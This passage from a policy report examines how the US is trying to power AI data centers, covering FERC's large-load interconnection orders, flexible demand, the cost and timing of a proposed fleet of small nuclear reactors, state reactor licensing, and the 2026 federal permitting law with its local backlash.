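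The American Affairs essay proposes a more ambitious process called an open season. A utility would announce how much capacity it could add in each area, and data centers would bid for it with binding commitments. The utility would build only if the bids covered the added cost, and any surplus would lower other customers' rates. Winners could sell their rights but not hoard them. An auction would measure real demand much more reliably than a forecast does. But it would also favor the richest companies, and a utility could still overspend on what it builds.

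### Connecting sooner by using less at peak hours

Utilities build the grid for its busiest hours, so much of it sits partly idle the rest of the year. Duke University researchers estimated that the country could add up to 100 GW of demand without major new plants or lines if customers cut 0.25 to 1 percent of their annual use when the grid is most strained, Fortune (2026) reported. Heatmap reports Duke's estimate as 126 GW for a 1 percent cut by data centers.

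For the 500-megawatt data center, a 0.25 percent cut means shutting down for about 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44. It could also use batteries or its own generators during those hours. Based on SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate, the lost computing would cost around $125 million a year, while connecting a year earlier would bring in $50 billion. Even if those figures are far too high, accepting the cuts in exchange for an earlier connection looks very good for the developer.

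Yet most large data centers still expect full power at all times, and some technology companies, including Meta, acknowledge that they are largely unwilling to cut back. One reason may be that few grid operators offer anything in return. Grid operators are cautious because they can't yet verify how a data center will behave in an emergency, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*. If a data center promises to cut its use and doesn't, other customers could lose power. A sudden drop in demand from several large data centers can also destabilize the grid. A contract with automatic controls and heavy penalties would address the first risk, and planners could address the second by limiting how quickly each site may change its demand.

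Developers and utilities have a similar dispute over on-site power plants. A data center that uses 500 megawatts and generates 500 megawatts normally needs almost nothing from the grid, and developers want planners to study it on that basis. Utilities want to plan for the full 500 megawatts in case the plant breaks down. Equipment that automatically disconnects the data center when its plant fails would make the developers' method much safer.

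FAI's main recommendations of February 2026 omit flexible demand. This is surprising, because flexible demand may be the quickest way to connect data centers while the country waits for new power lines.

### What FERC did

FERC missed Wright's deadline. On June 18, 2026, it issued six "show-cause" orders giving regional grid operators 60 days to prove that their rules were adequate. The operators serve almost two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. FERC wanted faster studies, protection against cost-shifting, clear rules for data centers with their own power, services for flexible customers, and quick reviews of new plants near large loads.

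Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this was less than the Trump administration had wanted but kept the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

Majkut and colleagues compared the six grid operators' existing rules with each of FERC's five aims and found them plausibly good enough in only 6 of the 30 cases. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, did best. The rules were weakest on protection against cost-shifting.

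FERC's own authority is also limited. PJM had proposed to cut power to large loads when the grid was strained if they had not brought matching new generation. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The states therefore had a strong objection to Wright's request. The decision also makes the White House pledge harder to enforce, since PJM's rule would have given data centers a strong reason to bring their own power.

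The operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible demand, new generation and clearer costs. One year would be a big improvement for the imagined data center, although it would still have to wait for any equipment found necessary in the review.

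Some of what FAI recommended in February has therefore begun to happen:

| FAI's recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Clear procedures for large loads | FERC demanded them in June, and operators filed proposals in November |
| Consider cheaper grid technologies first | FERC's June orders require operators to consider them for large loads |
| Data centers carry the risk of new equipment | FERC requires agreements that recover the cost even if a project never opens, but states still control retail rates |
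| Penalties, automated processing and planning for a range of demand | Not among the five aims of FERC's June orders |
| Federal approval of major lines and shorter environmental reviews | Needs Congress |

The agreements in the third row protect other wholesale customers, according to Latitude Media, and FERC's commissioners said protecting households was up to the states. FAI may have had little to do with any of this. Wright had asked for large-load rules before FAI published either paper, and many companies and state regulators had pressed FERC on the same points. The changes FAI considers most important, on transmission lines and environmental review, are still up to Congress.

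## Permits for power: the small-reactor plan and the bill in Congress

Data centers need new power plants as well as fast grid connections. In his April 2025 interview on TBPN, Hammond saw natural gas as a near-term bridge for data centers, according to TBPN Digest, though he thought the grid needed fixing before investment in gas would fully pay off. For the longer term, he was optimistic about advanced geothermal, which uses oil-industry drilling methods to reach hot rock deep underground. He also saw a realistic path for small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts each and use standard parts that a factory can make in quantity.

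Hammond suggested spending $600 billion of tariff revenue on 200 reactors of one standard design, with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum in charge. He conceded that nuclear power isn't profitable without a large government backstop. The suggestion comes from a summary of an interview, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished plan, but its numbers are specific enough to test.

Gas is a slow stopgap. Heatmap reported in early 2026 that new gas turbines take five to six years to deploy. At that pace, a large plant ordered now would open after 2030. Finishing every gas plant planned for data center sites would also raise US power emissions to about 10 percent above their 2025 level, according to a BloombergNEF estimate that Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) cite in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*.

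Hammond was right to put geothermal later, because most of North America's "superhot" rock lies about eight miles down, and the United States' largest traditional geothermal plant reaches only about two and a half. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, estimates that 1 percent of that rock could support 7.5 terawatts of capacity, several times what the United States has today.

### What $600 billion would buy

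Hammond's figures come to $3 billion a reactor. At 300 megawatts each, 200 reactors would have a capacity of 60 gigawatts and cost $10,000 per kilowatt. Running 90 percent of the time, they would add roughly a tenth to American electricity generation. Their average output would be a little over half of what China added in 2024.

| Project | Capacity | Cost | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's 200 reactors | 60 GW | $600 billion | $10,000 |
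| Darlington, Ontario: four small reactors, under construction | 1.2 GW | about $15 billion | $12,500 |
| Vogtle, Georgia: two large reactors, finished in 2024 | 2.2 GW | about $35 billion | $16,000 |
| NuScale's project for Utah utilities: six small reactors, canceled in 2023 | 0.46 GW | $9.3 billion | $20,000 |

These totals treat interest and inflation differently, so they are only a rough guide. Darlington is the closest match because its reactors are 300 megawatts each. Ontario's power company expects the first to cost about $5.5 billion, including equipment that all four will share, and the other three about $3.2 billion each. Hammond's $3 billion is therefore too low for the first few reactors but plausible for later copies, if Ontario's estimates hold. They may not, given that Vogtle cost more than twice its original budget.

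Building one design many times is the best answer to this problem because crews and suppliers get better with practice. Small reactors also put less money at risk at once. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2025) at Columbia University notes that they should take less time to build, which reduces interest costs, and that a utility can commit to one without risking bankruptcy. By contrast, South Carolina's utilities spent $9 billion on two large reactors and abandoned them in 2017.

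The tariffs have raised much less than $600 billion. That figure may come from Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, who predicted about that much per year shortly before Hammond's interview. The Treasury collected about $195 billion in customs duties in the 2025 fiscal year, up from $77 billion the year before. At the 2025 rate, paying for the reactors would take all tariff revenue for three years, or the increase alone for five years. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, which were a large part of the total. Burgum would also need Congress to approve the spending.

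Tariffs also make reactors more expensive. The United States lacks significant domestic suppliers of several metals that reactors need, including hafnium and yttrium, according to a 2024 Energy Department report cited in thinc.blog's *Trump Tariffs Will Cripple SMRs* (2025). China restricted exports of yttrium in April 2025 in response to the tariffs.

Even with funding, most of the reactors would come online in the 2040s. An order from Trump requires the NRC to rule on a reactor application within 18 months, according to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Darlington's first reactor should take about five years to build. If Congress funded the plan in 2027, the first reactor might open around 2034. France, the usual example of a fast nuclear buildout, added about 50 GW between 1977 and 1990. At that pace, the last of Hammond's 60 GW would come online around 2050.

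The small-reactor plan fits the administration's goal of raising nuclear capacity from 100 to 400 GW by 2050, which Wagner (2026), the director of Idaho National Laboratory, described in testimony to Congress. But it comes far too late for the 50 GW that Anthropic expected AI to need by 2028.

Upgrading existing reactors would probably be a better first use of the money. Alva Energy, a startup, says it can add 200 to 300 megawatts to a reactor by installing new turbines and improving its steam generator, for about $1 billion per gigawatt, a tenth of Hammond's price. Alva hopes to add about 10 gigawatts this way through the 2030s, while the Biden administration's Energy Department put the potential of upgrades at 2 to 8 gigawatts, according to Heatmap. Even at several times Alva's price, upgrades would be cheaper than new reactors.

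### Should states license small reactors?

Hammond also hoped for a change in who approves reactors. Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a company that designs very small reactors, sued the NRC on December 30, 2024. In their *Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2024), they asked a federal court in Texas to overturn the NRC's claim to authority over reactors like Last Energy's.

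The plaintiffs in *Texas v. NRC* are challenging the "Utilization Facility Rule", under which the NRC controls all nuclear reactors (Conley, Mazzone and Richards, *Let My Nuclear Reactors Go*, 2025). The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC authority over reactors that use enough nuclear material to matter for national security, or use it in a way that could affect public health and safety. The plaintiffs say some small reactors do neither. Last Energy's reactor sits in a sealed container with steel walls twelve inches thick, according to the *Texas v. NRC First Amended Complaint* (2025).

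If the government settled on the plaintiffs' terms, the reactors covered would no longer need an NRC license. Camacho (2025) reported in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* that states would probably oversee them instead unless Congress intervened. Hammond wanted the Justice Department to settle so that states could set up their own licensing boards, and said Utah was already preparing.

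The NRC called the suit meritless and said the plaintiffs had filed it in the wrong court, according to Law360's *State of Texas et al v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2024). In June 2025 the judge paused the case until September 29 after the two sides reported possible settlement terms, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC's SMR licensing paused until September* (2025). By then Florida, Louisiana, Arizona's legislature and more reactor companies had joined the suit. It is unclear whether the two sides have reached an agreement.

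A settlement might not help Hammond's reactors. Last Energy's design produces 20 megawatts, so 200 of them would supply only 4 gigawatts. A 300-megawatt reactor holds far more fuel, so it is much harder to argue that an accident could not affect the public.

There is also a good safety case for federal licensing. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s because the previous agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A state that wants a reactor factory and its jobs would face the same conflict of interest, while neighboring states would share the danger from an accident. Many states already license medical and industrial radioactive materials, but they don't have the NRC's reactor specialists. A guest on the Center on Global Energy Policy's podcast said the NRC does "a really good job" once it has a specific application, even for a new type of reactor.

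A single national regulator also suits a standard reactor, because the NRC can approve the design once and then check each site, while fifty state boards could each ask for changes. Camacho reported that many people in the nuclear industry feared a win for the plaintiffs would hurt the industry. The 18-month deadline looks like a better way to speed up decisions, provided the NRC keeps enough staff to meet it.

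### How reviews and lawsuits delay a project

Permitting law has mainly been Hochman's subject at FAI. NEPA applies when a project needs a federal permit, federal money or federal land. If a power line to a data center has to cross a national forest, for example, the Forest Service first checks whether the line belongs to a class of projects exempt from full review. If not, it may write a short environmental assessment. If the line could do significant harm, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, which means consulting the public on what to study, publishing a draft, taking comments, publishing a final version and signing a decision.

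That full process now takes almost four years on average, according to *Letter of Support for Permitting Reform*, a coalition letter that Hochman (2025) signed. The letter compares this with 2.2 years in the 1970s. The earlier figure covers only highway projects, so the comparison is loose, but reviews have clearly become slow.

NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project as long as it has studied the harm properly, so opponents who sue after an approval challenge the study. A judge who finds a gap in it may cancel the approval and order the agency to do more work, after which opponents can sue again. Agencies respond by writing longer reviews, which take more time and give opponents more to challenge. Hochman's letter calls this a "litigation doom loop".

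Lawsuits delay projects by nearly four years on average, according to *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*, a comparison of bills on the website of Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat. A power line with a four-year review and a four-year lawsuit would take eight years to clear both. Most projects avoid such a long delay, but investors can't easily predict which ones will. In May 2025, the Supreme Court made these suits harder to win by telling judges to defer more to agencies.

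### Hochman and permits that last

Even a fully permitted project can lose its permits when a new president takes office. The Biden administration canceled the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and the Trump administration ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms that were already under construction. Heatmap reported that Trump's orders also worried oil and gas executives, since a future Democratic president could do the same to their projects.

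The FREEDOM Act, which two Democrats and three Republicans introduced in the House in early 2026, was meant to stop this. Hochman and FAI talked with the lawmakers who drafted it. The bill would have barred federal agencies from revoking a permit or halting work on a fully permitted project unless there was no other way to prevent "a clear, immediate, and substantiated harm." Companies that lost money because the government revoked a permit or missed its deadlines could have claimed compensation, up to the capital they had invested. If an agency was late, a court could have made it pay outside contractors to finish the review.

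Hochman praised the bill because it was "tech-neutral" and covered both permitted projects and those still waiting for permits. He also had a political reason for including wind. Senate Democrats "have made it clear that they expect protections against permitting abuses", he told Heatmap. The House had passed another permitting bill, the SPEED Act, in December 2025, but Republicans added an exception that would let the administration keep blocking offshore wind. Only 11 Democrats voted for it, and it stalled in the Senate.

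He was right on both counts. A bank lending to a gas plant or a wind farm wants to know that the project's permits will outlast the next election, and senators from one party won't vote for a guarantee that protects only the other party's projects. But such a guarantee also makes bad permits harder to withdraw, and taxpayers might have to compensate companies for very large projects. It also wouldn't force an administration to offer new areas for wind farms, so the FREEDOM Act would not have stopped Trump from closing millions of acres of federal waters to them.

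### The law Trump signed

The permitting bill that became law was a larger one, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, negotiated by four senators, two from each party. It was introduced as S. 5653 on September 30, according to the official record, U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House later passed it 249 to 176, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026). House Democrats voted 165 to 46 against it. Trump signed it on December 3.

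The law limits the length and scope of environmental reviews, restricts lawsuits over permits and protects permits already issued, as Geman (2026) reported in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*. It also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines and includes measures to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. In February, FAI had asked Congress for shorter reviews and federal approval of major lines, and the law includes a version of both.

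The biggest change for the line through the national forest may be in the rules for lawsuits. As the bill stood in October, opponents would have had 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, and judges could have sent a faulty review back to the agency without canceling the permit. Pacific Legal Foundation's *S.5653 Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) Coalition Letter* (2026), from supporters of the bill, lists both changes. Opponents normally have up to six years to sue, so the developer would know much sooner whether it faced a lawsuit. But a company could finish a damaging project while the agency was still correcting its review, which would leave opponents who had won in court with very little.

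Much now depends on the agencies. Trump has promised an infrastructure boom, while Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the four negotiators, wants more renewable energy, which the administration has not been keen to support, as Portuondo (2026) noted in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*. Agencies also need enough staff to meet deadlines. The Federation of American Scientists made that point in the title of its article, *BAAJA Assumes a Government We Haven't Built Yet (But Should)* (2026), and Hammond makes a similar argument about state capacity.

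### Does it help polluting data centers?

In *This bill will fast-track the dirty data center buildout* (2026), the environmental law group Earthjustice warned that the bill would speed up pipelines, power plants and "dirty data centers" at the expense of clean water, tribal rights and endangered species. A coalition of 185 groups made much the same objection, and one member called the bill a "golden ticket" for AI data centers, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026).

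Supporters replied that the bill would make data centers protect households from higher energy bills, and some said it wouldn't help data centers at all. Neither side was quite right, according to Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Supporters also argued that delay was hurting clean energy. Whitehouse said the country had no more years to lose "as clean energy projects sit on the sidelines" (quoted in Trembath, *On Anti-BAAJA Bullshit*, 2026).

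Earthjustice is right that the law will help data centers that run on gas, because it makes pipelines and gas plants easier to approve. But new transmission lines can carry wind and solar power to data centers that would otherwise burn gas on site. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether the Trump administration approves renewable projects as readily as gas ones, and its record gives critics good reason to worry that it won't. After the bill passed, Earthjustice said in *How Earthjustice Will Work to Shape What BAAJA Becomes* (2026) that its lawyers would secure the law's benefits and fight its harmful provisions.

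### What federal reform cannot reach

Most data centers are on private land, so their developers need approval mainly from state and local governments. The new law weakens some state powers, including the power to challenge projects over water quality, but leaves local zoning in place. A county can still declare a moratorium, which stops new approvals for a set period, or refuse to rezone a site.

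In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 total bans, according to Liu and colleagues. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers.

In Heatmap's polling, 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion in planned investment, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes.

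Before the vote, FAI argued in its February paper on the grid that data centers can hold down household bills if they pay their share of grid costs, and the new law moves in that direction. This is only a partial answer, because people also object to noise, heat and water use, which FAI's main recommendations did not address. The law offers local governments technical help with assessing projects, which may lead to better decisions but gives residents little reason to want a data center.

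Developers may have to provide that reason themselves. Amazon has stopped using nondisclosure agreements for pending projects, and Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects companies to offer towns more visible benefits, such as paved roads, a new school or a better hospital. Such an offer is likely to help a project stuck at the county board more than another federal deadline would.
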